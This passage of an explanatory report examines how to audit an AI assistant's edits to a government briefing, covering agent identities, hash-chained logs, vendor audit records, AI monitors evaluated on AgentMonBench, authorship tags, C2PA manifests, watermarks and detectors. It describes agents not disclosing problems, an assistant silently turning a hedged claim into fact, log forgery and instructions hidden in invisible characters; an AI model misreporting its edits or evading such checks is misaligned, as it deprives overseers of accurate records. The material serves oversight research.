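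These conventions fit the rows on the model and the tool calls well. But they exist mainly to help engineers see how running software behaves, and they offered no standard field for a sentence before and after an edit. A ministry could collect events through OpenTelemetry and then use PROV to connect the documents.

### Whose name is on the edit

An assistant can work with an official's access or with its own, which Microsoft calls user-delegated and app-only permissions. When it uses the official's access, its activity is mixed with the official's in the mail server's logs, the file store's logs and the version history, so an auditor needs a separate activity log to tell which actions were whose.

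Scout's design avoids much of this. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Scout agent opens a new category of always-on Autopilots*, each Scout agent has its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts, so its work traces back to a known actor. Microsoft says it also removes that identity's credentials from logs, which should stop anyone reading the logs from using those credentials.

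Even when agents have separate identities, an auditor may need to check more than one log. Microsoft warns that agent sign-ins may appear in any of Entra's four types of sign-in log, because agents can sign in with either kind of permission. Microsoft provides a filter that separates three kinds of agent account from everything marked "Not Agentic".

A separate identity can also hide the person behind the work. If the log shows only that Scout changed sentence 12, nobody can tell which team or official it was working for, so the entry needs to name them as well as Scout. The identity also doesn't show whether the account should have had its access. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026), an article from a software vendor, points out that Anthropic's transcripts record what an agent did but cannot confirm that anyone properly granted its access.

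Entra identifies agents to the organisation that runs them. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that would also tell outsiders when they are dealing with an agent, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. They also discussed how such measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power. If the ministry's assistant emailed a regional office under such an identifier, the office could record the message as an AI's summary rather than a colleague's view.

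The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. Among other things, it asked how organisations could log an agent's actions verifiably and link them to a person's authorisation. NIST invited comments on a possible project and set no requirements.

### Detecting changes to the log

Suppose someone changes the log's entry for pass 17 to read "40 of 40 hospitals" before the parliamentary committee sees it. A hash chain can expose such a change. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, and changing even one character produces a very different code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256-bit codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

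For each new entry, number n, the logging software takes these steps:

1. Write the entry's content, C(n), including its number and time.
2. Fetch the hash of the previous entry, H(n−1), or a fixed starting value if this is the first entry.
3. Compute H(n) = SHA-256(H(n−1) followed by C(n)).
4. Store C(n), H(n−1) and H(n) together.

An auditor checks the log by recomputing every hash, starting at entry 1. If someone has altered entry 17, its recomputed hash will differ from the stored one and from the copy inside entry 18. Deleting entry 17, inserting an extra entry or swapping two entries also breaks the chain.

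A forger with full access to the log could still pass this check by recomputing the hashes of entries 17 to 30, which takes a computer well under a second. To prevent this, the ministry has to store a recent hash where the forger can't alter it. If it emails H(18) to the national archive on Wednesday evening, any later change to the first 18 entries will produce a hash that doesn't match the archive's copy. It should send Friday's final hash as well, because deleting entries from the end leaves a shorter chain that still passes the check.

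The chain protects an entry only after the software has written it. If the software wrongly recorded "40 of 40 hospitals" on Wednesday afternoon, the chain will preserve that error. If pass 17 left no entry, the entry for pass 18 will link to the one for pass 16. The auditor could still notice the omission by checking the log against the schedule or the version history. The schedule called for 30 passes, so 29 entries would suggest that one is missing, and the version history may contain a save at 14:00 with no matching entry. Work that starts when a message arrives has no expected total to compare with the log.

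Deleting personal data would also break the chain, for example if the assistant had read an email about an official's illness and the log held a copy. The ministry can avoid this by storing the email elsewhere and putting only its hash in the log. It should add a random value to the email before hashing and delete that value along with the email. Otherwise someone who guessed the wording could confirm the guess from the hash.

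NASS's paper recommends tamper-evident logs for high-risk filings. It would "lock down" the logs' whole life cycle by giving them the same security as the primary records and setting clear rules for retention and redaction.

### What administrators can export

Microsoft 365 keeps its audit log in Purview, the company's compliance software. Microsoft says Purview automatically creates a record when a user interacts with Copilot, its AI assistant. The record shows who the user was, when and where the interaction took place, and which files Copilot opened. For each file, it also includes details such as the name, location and sensitivity label, whether the action succeeded, and whether the software detected hidden instructions meant to hijack the AI.

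CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026) points out that an audit row shows that a conversation happened and which files it touched, but not what was said. For agents made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft says a separate tool "attempts to retrieve" the chat text behind an event. If pass 17 had left only an audit row, the auditor would learn that the AI opened the hospital returns and the briefing, but not that it deleted the word "may".

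Pass 17 involved no user interaction, so an administrator should test what record an unprompted pass by Scout leaves before relying on one. Scout also works outside the Microsoft 365 applications. Microsoft says it runs commands on the user's computer and controls a browser. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reproduces a Microsoft notice stating that the preview sends some data outside Microsoft 365, including to models that run through GitHub, and that an administrator must explicitly accept this.

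Logs might not be kept long enough for the March inquiry. *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (Asböck, 2026) reports that Purview keeps records of administrators' changes to agents for 180 days, or 365 days with Microsoft's E5 licence. If the 180-day limit applied to pass 17, the record would expire on 8 March, perhaps a few days before the committee wrote. Asböck also found that these logs omitted changes to Microsoft's prebuilt agents and to SharePoint agents. Microsoft provides audit logs for other companies' AI applications only if the customer turns on pay-as-you-go billing.

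Anthropic offers two main records of Cowork activity. The Compliance API, which lets other software fetch an organisation's records, returns transcripts of whole sessions. An OpenTelemetry export sends events, as they happen, to a system the customer runs. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, describes the transcripts as the record of "what was said" and the telemetry as the record of how the software is running.

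OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode* explains that on Enterprise and Edu plans, the company's Compliance API captures the transcripts and documents that ChatGPT makes from recorded meetings. OpenAI deletes the audio as soon as it has transcribed it, so an auditor cannot check a disputed sentence against the recording.

| Record | Main contents | Retention | Main omissions |
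|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot audit log | User, time, application, files opened | 180 or 365 days, if Asböck's figures apply | Wording of prompts and answers |
| Cowork transcripts, sessions on a user's computer | Prompts, answers, tool calls, text results, model | Six years, or the organisation's own period | System prompt, model's reasoning, images, PDFs |
| Cowork transcripts, sessions in the cloud | Prompts, answers, tool calls, text results | No default period | Model's reasoning, images, name of any scheduled task |
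| Cowork telemetry | Tools, timing, approvals, model, cost | Up to the customer | Most content, unless administrators turn it on |
| ChatGPT record mode | Meeting transcripts and summaries | The organisation's own policy | Audio |

Nothing in the table has a separate field for a sentence's wording before and after an edit. An auditor can probably work out the wording in Cowork from the tool call that saved the draft, but with the Copilot log she would also need the document's version history.

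### Cowork's missing audit trail, and what has replaced it

Cowork's records were much less complete earlier in 2026. Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* then warned that audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports captured none of its activity, and told organisations that needed an audit trail not to enable Cowork for regulated work. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* gave the missing records as the most critical reason for keeping the product disabled across the university.

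Anthropic has since closed most of the gap for customers on the Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced the session transcripts as a beta, and *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security, gives 26 August as the date of general release. The guide adds that the audit log, a simpler file that administrators download, still contains no Cowork events. An older article that reports "no audit logs" is therefore right about that file but out of date about the transcripts. Customers on the cheaper Team plan can use the telemetry but cannot retrieve transcripts.

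The remaining weaknesses mostly affect scheduled work. If the ministry ran its assistant as a scheduled Cowork task in the cloud, the 30 passes would appear as 30 separate sessions. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* states that no field carries the task's name or schedule. The sessions would also belong to the agent rather than to an official, and a separate field would identify the person who started the run. The user ID filter excludes every session that an agent owns, so an auditor who filtered by that person's ID would find none of the 30 and would have to search by time.

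Once she had found the session from 14:00 on Wednesday, she could read the assistant's tool calls in the transcript, which should include the deletion of "may". By default, the system cuts each tool input and each text result at 10,000 bytes, so a long hospital return would break off partway unless she asked for the higher limit of about one megabyte. Figures that reached the model as an image would be missing. The message records for cloud sessions also lack the field that names the model, although records for sessions on a user's computer include it.

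According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Claude Cowork's telemetry records the model used for each request and whether a user approved each action, rejected it, or had already given permission. A shared identifier links everything that followed from one prompt. Administrators can also choose to record the text of prompts and answers, but only for certain sessions, which don't include scheduled tasks in the cloud.

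An auditor could also misread the telemetry's event numbers. Anthropic explains that the numbering restarts when a session resumes, so a repeated or lower number does not mean that someone removed an entry.

Anthropic captures transcripts from users' own computers only while the organisation has the Compliance API turned on, and nobody can add earlier transcripts later. Organisations can also lose existing records. Deleting a chat also deletes the transcript of any cloud session Claude started from it, and removing a Slack channel does the same for Claude Tag.

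### Who can read these logs

Searching the Purview audit log requires one of two special roles, according to CIAOPS. In an organisation that uses Anthropic's products, the primary owner turns on the Compliance API and owners create its access keys. The senior official who reviews the briefing would normally have neither form of access. On Friday she could use the log only if someone had put its contents where she works, either in a side panel or as marks in the text.

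Security and compliance staff usually read these records. They may be good at noticing that an agent opened a file it shouldn't have, but are unlikely to know whether the wording "have fallen" was justified. Anthropic tells administrators to name a reviewer before they turn the records on, because "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control".

The organisation may also depend on somebody else for the log. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts held in Valencia in March, notes that a supervisor may see only the final output when the important event happened earlier, in a tool or service whose logs another company controls. In the ministry's case, Anthropic would hold the Cowork transcripts on its servers. The telemetry would go to the ministry's system, but it would contain little of the text.

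### Can software find the entry that matters?

A complete log of the ministry's week would cover 120 sentence changes and all the reading behind them, which is far more than anyone could check in 20 minutes. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether language models could go through such material and pick out the decisions that a person should verify. They call a model that does this job a monitor. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 software tasks:

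- SpecGAP removes several conditions from the written requirements for a program, 484 in all. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining text does not specify.
- SilentSwap makes five changes to each program that contradict its requirements but still pass the existing tests.
- FeedbackTrace takes real sessions between programmers and coding agents and cuts each one off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to identify the decision behind the objection.

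SilentSwap is the closest to the ministry's problem. In one example, a program that scored answers by exact match is changed to accept answers with a similar meaning. It still runs and produces a score, but the score measures something different. Similarly, a briefing can still read well after the word "may" is removed, even though it now states a possibility as fact.

The team also developed the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which organises the material before the monitor reads it. Fixed rules build the graph without a language model. They divide the material into pieces of evidence, give each piece an identifier and a location, and group the pieces by activity. In a session, one group might contain the user's request, the agent's actions and its reply. Related activities form larger groups, with links between them where the evidence shows a connection. The monitor then judges which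 decisions matter.

Scores run from 0 to 1. Some use rules to measure whether the monitor pointed to the right evidence, and others use ratings from two AI judges of whether it understood the decision. The graph raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating SilentSwap's changes from 0.464 to 0.671. In the real sessions, Sol cited at least one correct piece of evidence 61% of the time with the graph and 55% without it. None of the eight models scored above 0.518 for describing the decision that the user later questioned, and the graph very slightly lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's score on that measure.

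The models did worse on long records. Without the graph, three models gave a correct piece of evidence for an average of 67% of real sessions in the shortest third and 42% in the longest third. The graph raised the average for the longest third by about 11 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues also checked for false alarms, using 50 real sessions with a decision worth reporting and 50 without.

| Monitor | Correct alerts without the graph | With it | False alarms without the graph | With it |
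|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

Suppose that three of the ministry's 120 changes deserve attention and that GLM-5.3's rates with the graph also hold for single edits. The model would flag one or two of the three, along with about 19 of the other 117. The senior official would have a minute for each of these roughly 20 changes. If she picked 20 at random, she would have about a 42% chance of including any of the three. With GPT-5.6 Luna, her list would probably include all three, along with about 98 false alarms.

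This projection is rough because the rates come from whole sessions, half of which contained a decision worth reporting, and because all the tasks were about software. SpecGAP and SilentSwap supply detailed written requirements to compare the code with, whereas the ministry's assistant has only the instruction to keep the briefing current. The team tried the graph in five research tasks with OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, and each time the agent disclosed a problem that it had not disclosed when run without the graph. But each comparison was a single pair of runs, and the study did not test whether the monitor helped people make better decisions.

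A monitor also depends on the log it reads. If the assistant never opened the note about the 400 patients, the monitor would have to infer from the search terms that something might be missing.

### Storage, privacy and legal discovery

A single briefing needs little storage. If the 300 emails and returns average 100 kilobytes each, one copy of them all takes 30 megabytes a week. Saving a new copy at each of the 30 passes would take 900 megabytes a week, or about 47 gigabytes a year. The log can avoid most of this by storing each version of a file once and referring to it by its hash.

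The officials' loss of privacy is more serious. A full log would show when each of them edited the draft, how often the assistant replaced their wording, and anything personal in the mail the assistant read. Anthropic warns that nothing masks passwords or personal data in the transcripts from users' computers. Cowork's telemetry includes users' email addresses and the paths of connected folders even when administrators have turned all content off.

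Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, since the logging that makes an agent accountable can become surveillance. They suggest research into layered audit trails, role-based access, and separate retention rules for routine data and for evidence. In the ministry, everyone on the team might see which sentences changed and when, while only an authorised investigator could open the emails behind a change. The workshop did not test any of these proposals.

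Lawyers may also want the log, because discovery in American litigation obliges each side to hand over relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control". Arnold & Porter's *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees' AI Agents* (2026) examines how this applies when employees use personal agents such as Claude Duet, OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse. The firm advises companies on such matters, so it has some interest in stressing the risk, but its examples are concrete.

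When an agent sends a work email and a private one, each message stays in its own account, but the agent records both in a separate log. A morning briefing may list a client's deadline next to a child's doctor's appointment. If the deadline is relevant to a lawsuit, someone has to redact the rest of the briefing line by line or argue about how much to hand over. An approval trail records what the user saw, what she authorised and when. The ministry's auditor would want this information, and so would an opposing lawyer trying to prove what an official knew.

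American courts have begun to rule on records of AI use. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. In February 2026, in United States v. Heppner, Judge Rakoff held that legal privilege did not protect 31 documents a defendant had made with a consumer AI tool. He also held that the defendant had waived privilege over his lawyers' advice by entering it into the tool. Arnold & Porter cautions that the ruling depended largely on the tool's consumer terms, so a court might treat a company's own system differently. No court has yet decided whether an agent waives privilege by summarising a lawyer's email as it sorts the inbox.

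An employer may also be unable to get the records it needs. If an employee's personal agent drafts a business email, the company may have the email, but the instructions, earlier drafts, memory and approvals stay in the employee's account with the AI provider. If an official connected her own Duet to her work mail and pasted its paragraph into the briefing, even a perfect log of the ministry's assistant would show only that she had added the text.

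Deleting logs sooner reduces what anyone can misuse or demand, but it could leave the March committee with nothing to examine. Within legal limits, the ministry could keep the copied emails for a few months and the short entries for years, along with a hash of each email and the random value used to make the hash. If someone later found the hospital's note about the 400 patients in another mailbox, the auditor could check whether it matched the text the assistant had read.

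## Ways of marking AI contributions in a text, and where they fail

The senior official normally has no access to the activity log, and the minister is unlikely to ask for it. Both read the briefing, so a mark attached to the text is more likely to reach them. The ministry could label the whole document, tag passages during drafting to show whether a person or the assistant wrote them, or attach signed metadata. It could also try to infer the AI's contribution afterwards, from a watermark or from the text alone.

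| Method | What goes in | Stored record | What a reader sees | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document label | Somebody's statement that AI helped | One or more lines of text | Those lines | Vagueness, or a decision not to disclose |
| Span tag | Each insertion, paste and edit as it happens | An origin for each stretch of text | Colours or notes beside the text | Untracked work, rewording, pasting into a new file |
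| Signed metadata | The content and statements about its history | A signed record, in the file or elsewhere | Nothing, unless software checks it | Edits in software that doesn't support the standard |
| Watermark | A secret key, used while the model writes | A statistical pattern in the choice of words | Nothing, without a detector | Short texts, copying, rewording |
| Detector | The finished text | None | A score | Small edits, unfamiliar kinds of text |

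### Labels for whole documents

Suppose the ministry prints "Prepared with AI assistance" at the top of each briefing. The label becomes true on Monday morning, when the assistant changes four sentences in its first pass. It reads the same on Friday, when about 52 of the 60 sentences have changed. The label doesn't show how many sentences the assistant changed, or which ones, so the senior official can't use it to choose which to check.

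A disclosure statement can give more detail, for example that the assistant updated the figures, edited the wording throughout and drafted the options for the minister. The official would then at least know to check the options. But whoever wrote the statement would probably count the deletion of "may" as editing the wording, if they knew about it at all. A statement written from memory would also be subject to the errors that Zindulka's team measured when people tried to recall what an AI had contributed.

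Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that readers placed less trust in people who disclosed AI use, because their work seemed less legitimate. Rewording the disclosure did not prevent this, nor did telling people about the AI beforehand or making disclosure compulsory.

The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that people lose trust in those who disclose using AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Even people who often used AI reacted this way. When Schilke and Reimann combined their results, the loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear.

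Hiding AI use is riskier than disclosing it, because exposure seems to damage trust more than disclosure does, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI*. An official who expects a small penalty for disclosing and a larger one for getting caught may disclose only when she thinks she is likely to be caught. Nobody yet knows whether the penalty will fade as AI use becomes normal.

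The effect may also depend on the kind of disclosure. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) examined how the amount of detail about AI use in news articles affects readers. It describes a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in the article, but found that some disclosures did not produce it.

Some loss of trust may be reasonable if the text is less reliable. But a reader can trust a briefing less without judging any better which of its claims are true. If the label makes the minister equally wary of all 60 sentences, she will doubt the correct figures as much as "have fallen". To find out whether a label helps readers judge accuracy, researchers would need to give people documents with known errors and count how many they found with and without the label.

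### Tags recorded during writing

A span tag marks a particular stretch of text with who or what produced or changed it. Software adds the tag during the writing, so nobody has to remember afterwards who did what.

*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes a research tool that places a text editor next to a panel for prompting a language model. The editor highlights AI-written text in orange and AI-influenced text in green. A timeline underneath shows how the document developed. According to *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024), the timeline uses grey blocks for the writer's own actions, purple for prompts and blue for AI responses that the writer used. Writers thought the tool would help them explain their use of AI to others.

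The green category improves on a simple choice between human and AI. But HaLLMark only records interactions between a writer and a model inside one editor. If an official reads the assistant's draft elsewhere and adopts its argument, there is no interaction to record. The timeline would also be less informative for the ministry's assistant, because it would show 30 sets of changes during the week but no purple blocks to show what anyone had wanted.

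Grammarly Authorship, a commercial product, works inside Google Docs and Microsoft Word. An overview from Grammarly lists six categories of text:

- typed by a human
- AI-generated
- modified with Grammarly's own generative AI
- pasted from a known source
- pasted from an unknown source
- edited with Grammarly or Google Docs.

Grammarly Authorship lets a reader open a colour-coded report or replay the document's creation from start to finish. The report's categories mostly describe how text entered the document. If an official reads a chatbot's answer on her phone and types it into the briefing, the software would presumably record it as typed by a human. Text pasted from a private browser window counts as coming from an unknown source, according to Chapman University's *Grammarly Authorship Is Now Available to the Chapman Community* (2024). According to Tarleton State University's *Grammarly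 for Education*, writers can also stop the tracking at any time. This protects their privacy but leaves gaps in the record.

Even a correctly recorded edit can mislead if the report displays it badly. Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) criticised Grammarly's Authorship report for the way it labelled text rewritten by the company's AI "Humanizer". The report highlighted this text in green under the heading "Typed by a Human", and only a subheading mentioned that Grammarly's AI had rephrased it. Grammarly has since changed the display, as Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) reports. The same problem could arise in any system that uses one colour for several kinds of editing.

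### Three rules for one sentence

A tagging system needs a rule for sentences that both a person and an AI have changed. It could name the last editor, mark any sentence that an AI has ever touched, or keep the full chain of edits. Suppose that an official wrote the sentence about waiting times on Monday and that no pass before pass 17 changed it. The three rules would then give these results:

| When | Change to the sentence | Last editor | Any AI contact | Full edit chain |
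|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | An official writes "Waiting times may have fallen in most regions" | Official | No | Official |
| Wednesday, pass 17 | The assistant deletes "may" | Assistant | Yes | Official, assistant |
| Thursday morning | An official writes "Most regions have seen shorter waits" | Official | Yes | Official, assistant, official |
| Thursday, pass 22 | The assistant restores "Waiting times have fallen in most regions" | Assistant | Yes | Official, assistant, official, assistant |

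The last-editor rule is the simplest, but on Thursday morning it attributes a claim to the official even though the assistant had made it definite the day before. By Friday it attributes the claim to the assistant again, but to pass 22. An auditor who looked up that pass would find an instruction to keep terms consistent, and might never check pass 17.

The "any AI contact" rule marks every sentence the assistant has touched, and later human work can't remove the mark. By Friday about 52 of the 60 sentences would be marked, whether the assistant had deleted a crucial word or moved a comma. If the next briefing started from this one and kept the marks, about 59 would be marked a week later. Readers would then learn little more from the marks than from the label at the top of the page.

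Only the full chain preserves what happened, but it is too long to display. The assistant alone would contribute 120 entries, and the officials' edits would add more. The software could store the whole chain and show a short note for each of the most important changes. The note beside this sentence might read "Assistant removed 'may' on Wednesday".

Deletions need special care because they leave no text to tag. If the software tags only inserted words, the sentence will appear entirely in the official's colour after the deletion in pass 17. The software therefore has to record the deletion in the sentence's history.

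Even a perfect chain would not show who checked the claim. An official might have typed the sentence without looking at the hospitals' figures, and three colleagues might have verified a sentence that the assistant wrote. The ministry would need a separate tag naming the person who checked the claim, the figures she used and the wording she approved. The tag should lapse when the wording changes, or Tuesday's check of "may have fallen" would seem to cover a later edit to "have fallen".

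### How programmers tag AI-written code

Software teams have more experience with this than ministries do, because they already record changes in small, named units. A programmer saves a set of changes as a commit, whose message can end in standard lines called trailers. In the project for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, contributors use a "Signed-off-by" trailer to certify that they have the right to submit the code.

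It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the kernel project's first policy on AI help arrived with Linux 7.0. The policy called for contributors to add an "Assisted-by" trailer naming the AI tool and model version. AI agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing the code and for the contribution as a whole. The "Assisted-by" trailer therefore records the AI's help and the "Signed-off-by" trailer records who is responsible for the result, while a single label on the document would not clearly separate the two.

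A trailer covers a whole commit, so it works best when commits are small. The trailer would apply to four sentences if the ministry committed each pass separately, but if it saved the week's work as one commit on Friday, the trailer would be no more precise than a label on the whole document.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from a company that makes an AI code editor, defines a common format for recording AI contributions alongside human ones. According to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*, a record identifies the lines, the AI and the conversation involved. Programmers usually look up a line's history with a tool called git blame, but Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that git blame can't show whether a person, an AI or both made a change.

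Agent Trace leaves each team to decide where to store the records. Records can become detached from the code they describe when programmers combine several commits into one, just as a briefing loses its history when someone pastes it into a template. One implementation, *agentdiff 0.1.25*, gives every record its own permanent identifier, meant to survive such changes.

The link to a conversation could be the most useful feature for the ministry. The ministry's assistant has no conversation to link to at pass 17, but a tag on the sentence could point to the entry in the activity log. The tag could then stay short, and an auditor could follow it to the sources. But line-by-line records are awkward for prose, because changing the margins in a word processor moves the line breaks, so the ministry would have to identify sentences instead.

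### When nearly every text has had AI help

A common objection to labels is that they stop being informative once almost everything carries one. Information theory can measure this loss. If half of all briefings involve AI, a correct yes-or-no label gives a reader one bit of information on average, the maximum for two possible answers. If 95% involve AI, the average falls to about 0.29 bits. At 99%, when a briefing without a label would be rare and surprising, it falls to about 0.08 bits.

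Kernel developers have been arguing about how to mark AI assistance. In July 2026 Christian Brauner proposed shortening the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM" because, he argued, naming models gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and added little useful information. Reviewers would still know from the shorter form to look carefully, according to Brauner, in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*.

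Other developers wanted to know what the AI had done. Brauner quotes a suggestion for notes describing AI use, from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". He preferred to drop the general rule and let each part of the project set its own. Jori Koolstra, quoted in a reply by Stoakes (2026), argued that the important information was what the developer had used the AI for, since this could affect how a reviewer approached the code.

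Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated Brauner's proposal to see whether there was a consensus. He also mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the trailers before accepting patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev replied that he had already tried a format that lists tasks, such as "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", and had found it easy to teach an agent to add it.

Another proposal would have removed the requirement for LLM attribution altogether, on the grounds that the data were flawed and had no clear purpose. In the proposal's thread, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that the trailers were already useful for many patches he handled. If contributors lied, he wrote, "that's on them". The project adopted the shorter trailer, but the guidance on the Linux kernel's documentation site no longer has a section on attribution. Human sign-off remains compulsory.

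Graded labels seem to answer the objection when a reader would treat the grades differently. Suppose the ministry's software sorted the week's 120 changes into 70 updated figures, 44 changes of wording, and six changes to how certain or how broad a claim was. The senior official could spend her 20 minutes on those six, more than three minutes each. The labels would still give her useful information even if every briefing in the government involved AI.

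But the grades have to be assigned correctly. An assistant that deleted "may" while tightening the prose might classify the deletion as a change of wording, leaving it hidden among the other 44. A second model could compare the sentence before and after the edit, as Belem's team did when it measured changes in certainty. The ministry could also check a random sample of the 44 each week to see how often the sorting was wrong.

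### Signed metadata and the C2PA standard

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching a signed record, called a manifest, to a photograph, a video or another file. The manifest contains statements about where the content came from and what happened to it, along with a hash of the content. The software that creates the manifest signs it with a private key. Anyone can check whether the content or the statements have changed since signing. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls this property "tamper-evident".

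Image and video files have room for a manifest, but plain text is only a string of characters, so C2PA encodes the manifest in variation selectors, invisible Unicode characters that normally choose between different forms of the character before them. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, explain that there are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can use them to write any binary record. A five-kilobyte manifest would add 5,000 invisible characters to the ministry's briefing, which has perhaps 9,000 visible ones. Constable and Hadley raised the scheme for discussion at the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the character standard, without recommending for or against it.

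According to the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 of the C2PA standard has three methods for putting a manifest in text: in invisible characters, in a visible comment block, or in the code of a web page. The comment block suits program code and formats such as Markdown, as *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1* shows, but it would look strange at the top of a ministerial briefing. C2PA's implementation guidance also describes storing manifests separately, in a repository.

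The invisible characters are supposed to survive copying and pasting, and they may when an official copies the whole briefing. If she copies only the summary, the manifest is either left behind or no longer matches the text. Security software may also remove invisible characters, because attackers can use them to hide instructions to AI systems. Once the manifest is gone, a reader can't tell from the text whether it ever had one.

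Frequent editing is a bigger problem for the ministry. If the assistant's software signed the draft after pass 17, the signature would no longer match the text once the official edited it on Thursday morning. Her word processor would have to support the standard and add a new manifest that refers to the earlier one. Otherwise a check would show that the draft had changed since Wednesday, but not what had changed or who had changed it.

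The best time to sign is probably when the briefing is finished. The ministry could sign Friday's final text together with a hash of its edit chain, and in March the committee could confirm that it had the version the minister read. The signature would not show whether the briefing's claims were true, such as a claim that waiting times had fallen.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

A statistical watermark hides a pattern in the words themselves, so it needs no extra characters. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and published in 2024, adds the pattern as the model picks each token. In a simplified version with one round, it works like this:

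1. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, as it normally would.
2. A secret key and the few tokens before this point together give each possible token a score of 0 or 1, which looks random to anyone without the key.
3. The software draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities.
4. It keeps the candidate with the higher score, or picks either one if they tie.

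The full system runs a knockout tournament with more candidates and new scores in each round. Someone with the key checks for the watermark by recalculating the scores of a text's tokens and averaging them. Ordinary text should average about 0.5.

In the one-round version, if the two candidates are different tokens, the winner scores 1 unless both score 0, so its average score is 0.75. If both candidates are the same token, there is no choice to make and the average stays at 0.5. If c is the probability that the candidates are the same, a watermarked text should average 0.75 − c/4, or 0.625 when c is 0.5.

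The average varies less by chance in longer texts, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n for n tokens. In a 2,000-token briefing, an average of 0.625 is about 11 standard deviations above 0.5, which is overwhelming evidence. In a 33-token sentence, the same average is only about 1.4 standard deviations above 0.5, which happens by chance fairly often. More rounds strengthen the signal, but it is still weaker in short texts than in long ones.

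Editing weakens a watermark because the model often has little choice about the next word. When the assistant copies an existing sentence, the next word is almost certain, so both candidates are nearly always the same. If c is 0.95, the expected average is 0.5125, and even 2,000 tokens would give a result only about one standard deviation above 0.5. An assistant that regenerates the whole briefing to change four sentences would therefore leave hardly any watermark in the 56 it copies. At pass 17 it only removed a word, so it may have written no new ones.

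Human rewording also damages the watermark's pattern. Each token's score depends on the tokens just before it, so changing one word also changes the scores of the next few. A watermark can identify only models whose developers add it and make detection possible. If the ministry's assistant used a watermark and an official's personal chatbot did not, finding it would suggest that the text came from the assistant, but failing to find it would rule out neither.

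### Detectors of mixed text

Detectors, by contrast, work on finished text from any source. Older ones classify a passage as written by either a person or an AI, which makes sense if an official wrote one paragraph and the assistant wrote the next. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) point out in *EditLens* that neither label fits well when an AI paraphrases a person's paragraph, because both have contributed to every sentence. By Friday, much of the ministry's briefing is mixed in this way.

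EditLens estimates how much an AI has edited a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers took texts that people had written before the 2022 wave of language models, had three AI models edit them, and measured how far each result was from its original. They then trained EditLens to predict that distance from the edited text alone.

The researchers also used the scores to classify texts as human, AI-edited or AI-generated. The table gives the F1 score for each category, which combines the share of that category's texts a detector finds with the share of texts it puts in the category that belong there. A perfect score is 100.

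| Detector | Human | AI-edited | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 76.4 | 43.2 | 89.0 |
| GPTZero | 77.3 | 50.9 | 89.8 |
| EditLens | 90.4 | 86.8 | 94.1 |

Pangram and GPTZero detected AI-generated text well but AI-edited text poorly. Three of the four EditLens researchers worked at Pangram Labs, which makes detectors, so independent tests are valuable.

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026), a version of the detector EditLens caught 91% of AI-edited texts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human ones. If an auditor ran it on 200 briefings, 100 of them AI-edited, it would flag about 91 of those and five of the others, so about 95% of its warnings would be correct. If only ten of the 200 were AI-edited, it would flag about nine of them and nine or ten of the others, so roughly half its warnings would be wrong.

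These edits were far heavier than the one at pass 17, because the researchers asked the models to change 30%, 50% or 70% of each text. Detection improved as the share of changed words rose. Shan and colleagues also found that AI editing leaves different traces from AI generation. Generated text had a wider vocabulary and less predictable word frequencies than human text, while edited text stayed close to its human original on both measures. A detector trained to recognise only generated text may therefore miss AI editing.

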